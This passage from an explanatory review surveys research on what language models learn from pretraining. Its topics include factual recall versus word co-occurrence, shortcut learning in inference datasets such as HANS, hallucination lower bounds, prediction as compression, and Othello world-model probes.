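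This led them to fine-tune a model on the direct statements until its loss stopped falling, reset the upper two thirds of the layers to their earlier values, and train it again on the same text. Accuracy on multiple choice rose from 58.2% to 71.3%, and on the two-step question from 38.8% to 51.2%. They argue that once the model has learned the word pairs, it predicts the text perfectly, which leaves no error to drive further learning. Resetting the upper layers removes many of the word pairs and raises the loss, so the lower layers can keep learning. Training only the lower third from the start didn't help, because the model then stored the word pairs there.

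The differences were smaller on real facts recently added to Wikipedia. After training on direct statements, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 61.3% of questions that needed several facts, compared with 66.2% with the reset and 74.6% after training on indirect passages.

The experiment shows more clearly than the counting studies that a model can associate the right words without learning a fact it can use. But the two texts differ in more than co-occurrence, because the indirect passages also give the model practice at linking two pieces of information, which the two-step questions require. And if the other cities vary from passage to passage, the right city may still be the one that appears most often with the country overall. Zhang and colleagues studied only fine-tuning on a few facts. In pretraining, a common fact may appear in thousands of contexts, some of which resemble their indirect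 passages.

Newer models still answer less accurately when a question asks for a fact indirectly. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Liu, Xiong and Schütze, 2026) compared direct questions like "What is the capital of Germany?" with short stories in which Alex arrives in Germany and heads for the capital. Nine open models generally did worse on the stories in all five languages tested. Both versions name Germany and have Berlin as the answer, so how often the two words occur together can't explain the difference. The gap shrank as models got larger in the Llama and Gemma families, which we would not have expected from Zhang and colleagues' results.

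### Relations inside the model

Frequent pairs may do more than strengthen individual associations. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how models represent whole relations, such as "capital of" or "plays the instrument". For some relations, a single linear map comes close to reproducing the model's computation for nearly every subject:

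$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

Here **s** is the model's internal representation of the subject in a middle layer, and **o** is the final representation from which it produces the answer. W and b are the same for every subject in the relation. Merullo and colleagues estimated them from eight examples per relation. They used the map to edit the subject's representation, for example to make the model answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. They measured how linear each relation is by the share of edits that worked.

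In OLMo, a family of models with public training data and snapshots, this measure correlated strongly with how often a relation's subjects and objects occurred together (r = 0.82). It correlated less with the frequency of the subjects (0.66) or the objects (0.59) alone. Nearly perfect linear maps appeared once a relation's subject-object pairs had occurred in the training data about 1,000 times on average for the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the OLMo model with 1 billion. In OLMo, it did not matter whether the model reached that number early or late in training.

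This fits the view that frequency helps a model learn something more general than separate word pairs, since a single map for each relation handles many subjects. But linear structure doesn't prove understanding. Much simpler models from 2013, which learned a fixed vector for each word from the words around it, had it too. In those models, subtracting the vector for "France" from the one for "Paris" and adding the one for "Spain" gives roughly the vector for "Madrid". Co-occurrence and factual association may therefore not be sharply distinct, because enough co-occurrences across many pairs can produce a representation of the relation.

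A linear map isn't necessary for correct answers either. The larger OLMo model named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although only 44% of the edits worked and a star and its constellation occurred together just 21 times on average.

### Familiar conclusions

More evidence for a fact should make a model better at recalling it, but should not affect its judgement of whether one sentence follows from another. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to test for a bias towards familiar statements.

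The researchers started with pairs such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas", where the second sentence follows from the first. Then they replaced the first sentence with a random statement about the same names, such as "George Bush resided in Texas". The second sentence is still true, but the right answer to whether it follows from the first is now almost always no. They checked by hand and found that it still followed by accident in about 10% of the new pairs. They also asked each model separately whether the second sentence was true.

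The models were about twice as likely to wrongly accept an inference when they already classed its conclusion as true: 1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 times for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 times for Google's PaLM-540B. The extra evidence that comes with frequent facts doesn't explain this, because in this design more information about George Bush can't justify the answer. GPT-4's difficulty with premises that contradict common sense, which Wu and colleagues found in their logic task, looks like the same bias.

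McKenna and colleagues found a second bias, which depends only on word frequency. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often implies a general one (anyone who sprints also runs). A model can therefore often be right by guessing that a rare phrase implies a common one, even if it ignores what the phrases mean. The three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly accept an inference when the first sentence used the rarer phrase.

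LLaMA and PaLM had no post-training, so post-training can't be the only cause. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this bias, which comes from pretraining, from an older one with similar effects, which models learn from flaws in the datasets used to train them on inference. McKenna and colleagues blame the objective of fitting natural text, but they didn't compare it with another objective. All three models learned from ordinary text, in which familiar statements are usually true, so the data may matter just as much.

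### Facts that appear once

In most of these experiments, the fact was in the corpus or the prompt. Kalai and colleagues' argument about made-up answers concerns facts that were in neither. They set a lower limit on a calibrated model's error rate, equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus. This limit is puzzling at first, because a model could memorise a fact it has seen once.

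The facts that appear once matter because they show how many are missing. Suppose that each statement about a birthday is an independent draw, and that person i comes up with probability p<sub>i</sub>. After N statements, the expected share of statements about someone who appears exactly once is the first sum below. The chance that the next question is about someone who has never appeared is the second:

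$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N}$$

The terms differ only by a factor of 1 − p<sub>i</sub>, which is almost 1 for anyone who is rarely mentioned. We can therefore count the first share and use it as a good estimate of the second, which we can't count. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

If a corpus contains a million statements about birthdays, and 200,000 of them concern people who appear only once, about 20% of new questions will be about people who don't appear in the corpus. Even a model that remembers every birthday in the corpus will have an overall error rate of about 19.9% if it guesses the rest, because a guessed date is right about once in 365 times.

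The model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". But if the corpus usually gives a date, a model that matches the corpus will usually give one too. A model that always declines to answer makes no errors, but it is a badly calibrated predictor of text, and the theorem allows less well calibrated models to make fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues prove the result by turning the text generator into a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the generator gives it a high enough probability. The generator's error rate must be at least about twice the classifier's error rate on a test with equal numbers of valid and invalid statements. For a person who isn't in the corpus, no classifier can tell the true birthday from a false one, so it is wrong half the time. If 20% of the questions are about such people, the classifier is wrong on at least about 10% of the test, so the generator's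 error rate is at least about 20%. Like calibration, this result doesn't depend on reading from left to right.

The argument needs several assumptions. The facts must follow no pattern, the questions must come up in the same proportions as in the corpus, and the model must have no other source of information. Each of these can fail:

- Many facts do follow patterns. Elazar and colleagues give the example of Enrico Fermi, whose name suggests an Italian birthplace, so a model can make a better guess than chance.
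- Users may ask mostly about well-known people, which would lower the error rate, or mostly about obscure ones, which would raise it.
- A model can look things up. When Kandpal and colleagues added three retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs to the prompt, accuracy improved most on rare facts.

Post-training can teach a model to decline when it doesn't know, so calibration isn't a fixed requirement. Kalai and colleagues agree that models can avoid made-up answers this way. They think models keep guessing after post-training partly because most benchmarks score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero. Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

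The theorem also gives only a minimum, which may be a small part of the errors models actually make. BLOOM failed on about three quarters of the questions with around ten relevant documents, although the corpus probably contained the fact in many of those cases. In the Google Research test, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro also often failed to recall facts they had stored.

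## Do shortcuts carry over when a pretrained model is trained for a task?

The bias towards familiar conclusions comes at least partly from pretraining. Many other well-known shortcuts come from the labelled examples that developers use to train a pretrained model for one task. Researchers have studied these shortcuts most closely in natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment (the hypothesis must be true if the premise is), contradiction (it can't be true) or neutral (it might be true).

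A model has to learn a rule such as "if the hypothesis contains 'never', choose contradiction" from the labelled examples, since ordinary pretraining text doesn't carry these labels. But pretraining can make a model more or less likely to learn such a rule, because it shapes what the model represents before it sees any labels.

### Clues in the labelled examples

Paid crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in two large inference datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (also called MNLI). Each worker received a premise and wrote one sentence for each label. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, the contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The neutral sentence added a purpose ("to help provide for her family"), and the entailed sentence was vaguer than the premise ("at least three people").

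Many workers used the same tricks, which left clues that researchers call annotation artefacts. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%. Negation words were associated with contradiction, general words like "animal" with entailment, and long sentences with neutral. Workers may have picked up some of these habits from the instructions, which included an example that changed dogs in a field to "animals outdoors".

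Gururangan and colleagues then split the test questions into easy ones, which this classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full inference models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. On one of MultiNLI's test sets, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The gap suggests the model relied on the clues, but it must also have used the premise, or it would have done far worse on the hard questions.

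Artefacts don make any individual example in these datasets wrong, so they are hard to remove by deleting examples. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in entailed and neutral sentences and becomes a clue to those labels.

*Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study by Poliak and colleagues in which models that saw only the hypothesis beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten inference datasets. In one test, pretrained models seemed to rely less on the hypothesis alone. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet scored only about 35% on MultiNLI when the premise was missing, whereas an older kind of network scored 45%. But normal training doesn't include missing premises, so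 the transformers may still use clues in the hypothesis when a premise is present.

### The word-overlap test

Some shortcuts use both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested three rules for choosing entailment:

- **Word overlap:** every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The rule wrongly accepts "The doctor paid the actor" after "The doctor was paid by the actor".
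- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. The rule wrongly accepts "The actor danced" after "The doctor near the actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. The rule wrongly accepts "The artist slept" after "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model could handle these with a second shortcut and still use the word-overlap rule.

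They then used templates to write 30,000 new sentence pairs, a test set called HANS, in which the rules are right half the time. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. This is how it did on HANS, where guessing would score 50%:

| Rule | Pairs where the rule is right | Pairs where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

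BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Yet other tests had shown that BERT was good at matching verbs with their subjects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed, and that training on MultiNLI hadn't taught it to use that information for inference. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, getting 76% correct, but they did equally well whether the rules gave the right or wrong answer.

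Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data raised BERT's score to 100% in every category, but BERT didn't always learn a rule that generalised. In one version, none of the passive sentences in the added examples entailed their hypotheses. BERT then scored 0% on passive sentences that did entail theirs, which suggests that it had learned a new shortcut from the added examples.

### Learning from a few exceptions

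BERT did better on the word-overlap pairs than three models without pretraining, but those models also had different architectures. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, made a cleaner comparison by including a BERT network that started from random weights. They fine-tuned every model on MultiNLI:

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS |
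|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but learned from about ten times as much text. So more pretraining made models less dependent on word overlap on this test.

To find out why, Tu and colleagues looked at the exceptions in the training data. By their count, 727 of MultiNLI's 393,000 training examples have a premise that contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it. They removed the non-entailed examples with the most word overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of examples at random didn't hurt performance.

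The pretrained models had therefore learned the right rule from the exceptions in the labelled data, not from pretraining. The 6.4% is about 25,000 examples, far more than the 727 with complete overlap, so examples with partial overlap probably helped too.

The models also needed longer training to learn the exceptions. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Rare examples contribute little to the average loss, just as rare patterns do in pretraining. A developer who stops training when the ordinary test score stops improving may stop before the model has learned the exceptions.

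Pretraining didn't help with every kind of exception. Tu and colleagues also trained the models to recognise duplicate questions and tested them on PAWS, where two sentences share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning. BERT-base scored 40.6% without pretraining and 36.1% with it, and no model scored above 43%. The training data contained 247 such exceptions, which may have been too few. Models trained directly on examples from each test quickly reached 100% on HANS, but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with nearly 12,000 examples. HANS uses short sentences from a few templates, so the gains on it may overstate how much pretraining helps with natural text.

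### Which features a pretrained model prefers

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested which rule a model learns when the labelled data fit two rules equally well. In one of their tasks, the main verb of every positive example ends in "-ing" and the sentence contains the word "the". The negative examples have neither feature. A model can therefore learn a linguistic rule about the verb or a surface rule about "the". The test sentences have one feature without the other, so the model's predictions show which rule it learned.

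They made 20 such tasks by pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features, such as sentence length and capitalisation. They pretrained three RoBERTa models on each of four amounts of text (1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words) and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, trained on about 30 billion words.

Most of the models could learn either surface or linguistic features when the labels were unambiguous. They needed 100 million words of pretraining to represent two of the linguistic features, but much less for the others. But when a surface rule and a linguistic rule both fit the labels, all the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly chose the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent preference for linguistic rules, and it still chose the surface rule much of the time.

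Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with exceptions that fit only the linguistic rule. Models with more pretraining needed fewer exceptions before they mostly chose that rule:

| Words of pretraining | Share of exceptions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
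| About 30 billion | Close to none |

This supports the finding on HANS that pretrained models learn more from exceptions to a shortcut. It also shows that a model needs far more text to learn to prefer grammar than to learn to represent it. An ordinary test score can easily hide this difference, as it did when RoBERTa learned from shuffled sentences.

The amount of text may not be the only cause of the preference. RoBERTa-base was trained on more varied sources, and Warstadt and colleagues used smaller networks for some of the smaller corpora. They also had no models trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words, the range in which the preference appeared. The preference also depended on the features being compared. The models rarely relied on sentence length but strongly preferred capitalisation to most linguistic features.

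### Why predicting a misleading word might help

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, every model was a masked language model. Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, gives a reason why this kind of pretraining could protect a model from misleading single words. Let X<sub>1</sub> be whether the misleading word is present, X<sub>2</sub> its context and Y the correct label. An ideal masked model learns the probability of the word given its context, which Chiang calls Π:

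$$\Pi = P(X_1 \mid X_2), \qquad I(\Pi; Y) \ge I(X_1; Y)$$

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that the masked model's prediction is at least as informative about the label as the word itself. This holds when the masked model predicts the word's probability perfectly and the context alone determines the label.

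Suppose half the comments in a dataset are hateful, and the name of a minority group appears in 80% of the hateful comments and 20% of the harmless ones. A classifier that only checks for the name is right 80% of the time. In the simplest case, an ideal masked model gives the name a probability of 0.8 in every hateful context and 0.2 in every harmless one, so a classifier that uses this probability is always right. The name's presence provides 0.19 nats of information about the label, while the predicted probability provides all 0.69 nats.

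The general proof uses the same idea. Given Π, the word's presence is independent of the context. The label depends only on the context, so the word's presence is also independent of the label given Π. Any information the word provides about the label is therefore already in Π.

A second theorem shows that a simple method can learn from Π as quickly as from the word. This matters because networks tend to rely on features that are easy to learn. But the theorem shows only that such a method exists, and fine-tuning may not find it. Chiang also notes that in practice the model receives the whole sentence during fine-tuning, including the misleading word.

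Chiang therefore tested the idea on two real tasks. In hate-speech detection, the misleading words were names of minority groups. In finding the names of people, places and organisations, they were the names themselves, which a model can memorise instead of using the context. He pretrained BERT-style models on each task's own text, with different rules for which words to mask:

| Pretraining | F1 on unseen names | Harmless comments wrongly flagged |
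|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 46.3% |
| Ordinary random masking | 56.5 | 25.1% |
| Misleading words never masked | 53.2 | 32.5% |
| Equally many random words never masked | 56.5 | 25.7% |

The last column covers only comments that mention a minority group. The last two rows have the same expected number of masked words, so the difference between them comes from which words the model had to predict. Predicting the misleading words helped, as the theory suggests. But about two thirds of the reduction in false alarms and about four fifths of the gain on unseen names occurred even when the model never had to predict those words, so most of the benefit must have another cause.

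A next-token model also learns to predict misleading words, but only from the words before them. Chiang didn't test a next-token model, so the experiments don't show whether masking is better in this respect.

### Style and sentence patterns

Larger next-token models can also pick up less obvious cues than single words. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) built seven kinds of cue into classification datasets. For one, they added "honestly" to reviews, more often when the rating was higher. For another, they had a language model rewrite texts in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, with the choice of author linked to the label. They then reversed these links in a second test set. On an emotion dataset, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 20.3% with the added word and from 73.7% to 18.7% with the imitated styles. They also tested Llama models with 7 to 13 billion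 parameters and found that larger models weren't reliably more robust.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) examined an even less visible cue, the order of parts of speech in a sentence. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples of facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. Facts about countries used sentences like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France".

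The researchers then tested five variants of each prompt, once with the pattern that belonged to that kind of fact and once with a pattern from another subject area. The first column illustrates the variants with a simpler question, and the others give accuracy for the smallest and largest models with post-training:

| Variant | 1B, own pattern | 1B, other pattern | 13B, own pattern | 13B, other pattern |
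|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ("Where is Paris located?") | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms ("Whereabouts is Paris situated?") | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms ("Where is Paris undefined?") | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words ("Quickly sit Paris clouded?") | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase ("Can you tell me where to find Paris?") | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With an area's own pattern, the 1B model did almost as well when antonyms destroyed the meaning as when synonyms kept it. With another area's pattern, its accuracy on the exact wording fell from 0.93 to 0.42. Larger models handled paraphrases better, but not patterns from another area. Accuracy was low with random words even when the parts of speech matched, so the pattern alone isn't enough.

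This experiment tests fine-tuning and doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Shaib and colleagues created the link between patterns and subject areas themselves, and every model they fine-tuned was already pretrained. They also kept the wording vague so that it wouldn't reveal the subject area. Apart from the name in the prompt, the pattern was therefore the main clue to which kind of fact was needed. Using the pattern led to good predictions on the training data, and no training example discouraged it.

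They also tested models without further fine-tuning, using tasks from a public instruction dataset. For each question, they called a prompt pattern familiar if the model answered it correctly and unfamiliar if not, then replaced words in both kinds with synonyms. On sentiment questions, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with the familiar patterns and 0.48 with the unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 with both.

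These results are weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these tasks. Part of the gap also comes from how the researchers sorted the patterns, because a model that fails a prompt in its original wording will often fail it with synonyms too, whatever the reason. The results show that the models are sensitive to phrasing, but not that they have tied certain patterns to certain subjects.

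### Finding out which shortcuts a model uses

A model may not use every clue in its training data, so *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether a classifier uses a clue by removing it. A language model proposes surface patterns from unlabelled examples, writing each as a short program that checks whether a text contains the pattern. Statistical tests then select the patterns that are associated with a particular label in two separate samples. GPT-4o makes a small edit to remove the pattern from a text without changing the correct label, and another model checks the edit. If the classifier's probability for the associated label consistently falls, the method counts the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

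The method found ten patterns in MultiNLI, including word overlap and negation. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it multiplied the odds of the associated label by ten. Judged only by correlations in the dataset, it would have ranked among the worst shortcuts.

The researchers also ran the test on sentiment, where words associated with a label are usually real evidence for it. None of the 13 patterns they tested counted as a shortcut, which is what a sound method should find. They checked 100 of the edited inference examples by hand, and the label was still correct in 94. But an edit can change more than the pattern it targets, and the method often removes several patterns together, so it may overstate the effect of each. It also can't find shortcuts that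 are hard to write as a program, such as a general style.

Ravuru and Srivastava found that stronger pretraining didn't help on every task. On HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap, RoBERTa scored 74% and BERT 52%. On a dataset of toxic comments, they measured each model's accuracy on the combination of label and identity group it handled worst. RoBERTa scored 56% and BERT 59%. RoBERTa's extra pretraining apparently made it less reliant on word overlap, but not on the link between identity groups and toxicity.

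Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned two small next-token models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on film reviews. In 99% of the training examples, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. Llama's accuracy on normal reviews fell from 93.2% when trained without this cue to 49.0%, no better than guessing, when trained with it. Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. Both models could learn the task, but when capitalisation predicted almost every label, they could fit most of the training data without learning to recognise sentiment.

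Singh then trained two simple classifiers on each model's internal states, one to detect the sentiment and one to detect the cue. Each classifier has a direction, w, along which it separates the two classes. The measure is how closely the directions line up:

$$\left|\cos(w_{\text{label}}, w_{\text{cue}})\right|$$

The value is near 1 when the model represents the cue and the label in almost the same way, and near 0 when it represents them separately. With the capitalisation cue, the final values were 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma. In another version, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The classifiers could easily detect this cue, but the values were below 0.01. Singh concludes that a cue does harm when its representation aligns with the label's, and that it isn't enough for the model to represent the cue.

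The results only partly support this. The speaker cue did less harm than capitalisation, but Llama still scored 30 percentage points lower on reviews without it than on reviews with it. That is twice the gap for word overlap on MultiNLI, where the directions were more closely aligned. Each result comes from a single training run. A low value therefore doesn't rule out a harmful shortcut, and removing the cue to see whether the answer changes gives more direct evidence.

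## What does prediction teach beyond surface statistics?

Most of the experiments so far were designed to find shortcuts, so they mainly showed what models had failed to learn. But a model can't predict text well without learning something about what produced it. The strongest argument for this is based on viewing prediction as a form of data compression.

### Prediction as compression

A program can use a language model to shrink a text file without losing anything. In the standard method, arithmetic coding, the program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens, and any number inside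 the interval identifies the whole text. To recover the text, a second program runs the same model and checks at each step which part contains the number.

A probable text ends up with a wide interval, and it takes few digits to write down a number inside a wide interval. The length in bits is about

$$-\log_2 p(x_1, \dots, x_T) \;=\; -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A language model's cross-entropy loss summed over a text, in bits instead of nats, is about the number of bits needed to compress the text using the model's predictions. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) therefore treats learning to compress and language modelling as the same task. A masked model that fills in its blanks one at a time could also compress text, so the link between prediction and compression doesn't depend on reading from left to right.

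The link between prediction and compression goes back to Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) notes that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used it to explain why models learn so much from unlabelled data. The idea is that rules compress better than lists. Suppose a corpus contains all 81,000 products of a three-digit and a two-digit number. A table of the answers would take over a million bits, while a program for long multiplication gives the same answers and takes only a few thousand.

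The shortest description of a text tends to include the rules that produced it. Working out what a program does helps to predict its output, and following the steps of a proof helps to predict its last line. A predictor will eventually stop improving if it learns only word sequences, and to get better it will need these rules or something equivalent. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) found that large language models could compete with standard compressors on text, and also on images and audio, which they had never trained on. Knowing which words go together can't explain the image and audio results.

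An ideal predictor must distinguish any two passages that give the next token different probabilities. A low loss doesn't guarantee this in a finite model, because the loss is an average and allows large errors in rare contexts. A model whose average loss is only 0.01 nats above the minimum could still be 10 nats above it on one token in 1,000. Where only one token is correct, that means giving it a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

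The training loss also doesn't account for the size of the model, whereas a true measure of compression counts the model as part of the file. A network large enough to memorise the multiplication table can therefore get the same loss on familiar products as one that has learned to multiply, but the memorised table doesn't help with new products. When training goes through a corpus only once, the model has to predict each text before learning from it, so training rewards general rules as long as the corpus keeps presenting new cases. But if two rules predict the corpus equally well, we can't tell from a low loss which one the model has learned.

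### When the text contains the intermediate steps

What a model can learn also depends on how much of the underlying process appears in the text. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves this for a linear predictor, an extremely simple model that scores each possible next token by a weighted sum over the preceding tokens and picks the one with the highest score.

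A linear predictor can't even compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. Now suppose that the training text includes an extra token, c, before the answer, and that c is 1 only if both bits are 1. A linear rule can produce c by checking whether a + b is more than 1.5. A second linear rule then gives the answer:

$$a + b - 2c$$

Each step is linear, but the model has to commit to a definite token in between, and this makes the whole computation nonlinear.

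Malach's theorem extends this to any function that a computer can compute efficiently. For each such function, there is a dataset of worked examples from which a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate it. If the working takes T steps, the predictor can learn each step with an error rate of ε/T, and the chance of a mistake anywhere will be at most ε. By contrast, no method can efficiently learn all of these functions from inputs and final answers alone.

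Malach trained a network with 775 million parameters and no attention layers to multiply two four-digit numbers by writing out the steps. The network did about as well as Goat, a transformer with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had fine-tuned for arithmetic. Malach concludes that much of the power of language models comes from next-token training rather than from a particular architecture.

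Much of that success comes from the intermediate steps in the data. Teacher forcing helps here because each token is easy to predict from the correct tokens before it, whereas in the path-star task the first token required several steps that the text left out. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable dataset exists. Ordinary text often omits the intermediate steps, and adding them can take a lot of work. Malach therefore proposes measuring how many intermediate tokens a task needs, and shows that using a more complex predictor can reduce that number.

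### The board inside an Othello model

To find out what prediction teaches, researchers need text generated by a process they fully know. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Othello players take turns placing discs and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. The researchers trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million random legal games. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "E3". The training data didn't include the board or the rules.

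On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate on the ordinary test games was still 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the model's internal state. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for similar probes on an untrained network. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so they also changed the internal state until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. Checked against the legal moves on the altered board, the model's new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, while its original predictions would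 have averaged 2.68. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

The successful probes were themselves small neural networks, which left some doubt about whether they were computing part of the board state themselves. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler encoding, in which the model represents discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. With these categories, a linear probe identified the state of the squares with up to 99.6% accuracy, and adding a single vector to the model's internal state at each layer was enough to flip a disc in its representation of the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5,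 and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

However, the model doesn't rely only on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from the middle of the game onwards, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions at that stage, which suggests that the model combines several methods.

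### Information the next token doesn't need

Much of the board has no effect on which moves are legal next, so it isn't obvious why next-token training would teach a model to track it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace this to the way the training signal travels through a transformer. For the internal state at any one position, they divide the gradient of the loss into parts:

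$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part comes from predicting the next token. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions, which can draw on this state through attention, so an error many tokens later can change what the model stores now. The shared part, which doesn't pass through this state, exists because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. A feature that the model learns because it helps in one place therefore tends to appear everywhere.

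One of Rofin and colleagues' artificial tasks shows why the pre-cached part matters. The model reads a string of random tokens and then has to produce the token that most often followed "A". Noticing that the last token was "A" doesn't help the model predict the next one, which is random, but it will need that information later. Models couldn't learn the task under "myopic" training, which blocks the signal from later predictions.

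They then trained an Othello model twice with the same random seed and the same order of games, and measured how far each part of the gradient moved the model towards its final representation of the board. These are the 95% confidence intervals:

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Other squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
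| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct part has no clear effect for squares that don't affect the next move. The model still learns these squares from the other two parts, but less reliably.

This helps to explain a weakness that Vafa, Chang and colleagues found in similar models in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They gave Othello boards random labels of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a pretrained model on 100 labelled examples, and examined how it labelled other positions. A model that relies on the full board state should treat any two different boards as separate cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.63 when the two boards allowed different moves and 0.46 when they allowed the same moves. It partly grouped boards by their legal moves, which are all it needs to predict the next move.

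Pretraining still helped a lot on new tasks that depend on the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to judge which colour had more discs, accuracy was 95.6% with pretraining on moves and 75.4% without.

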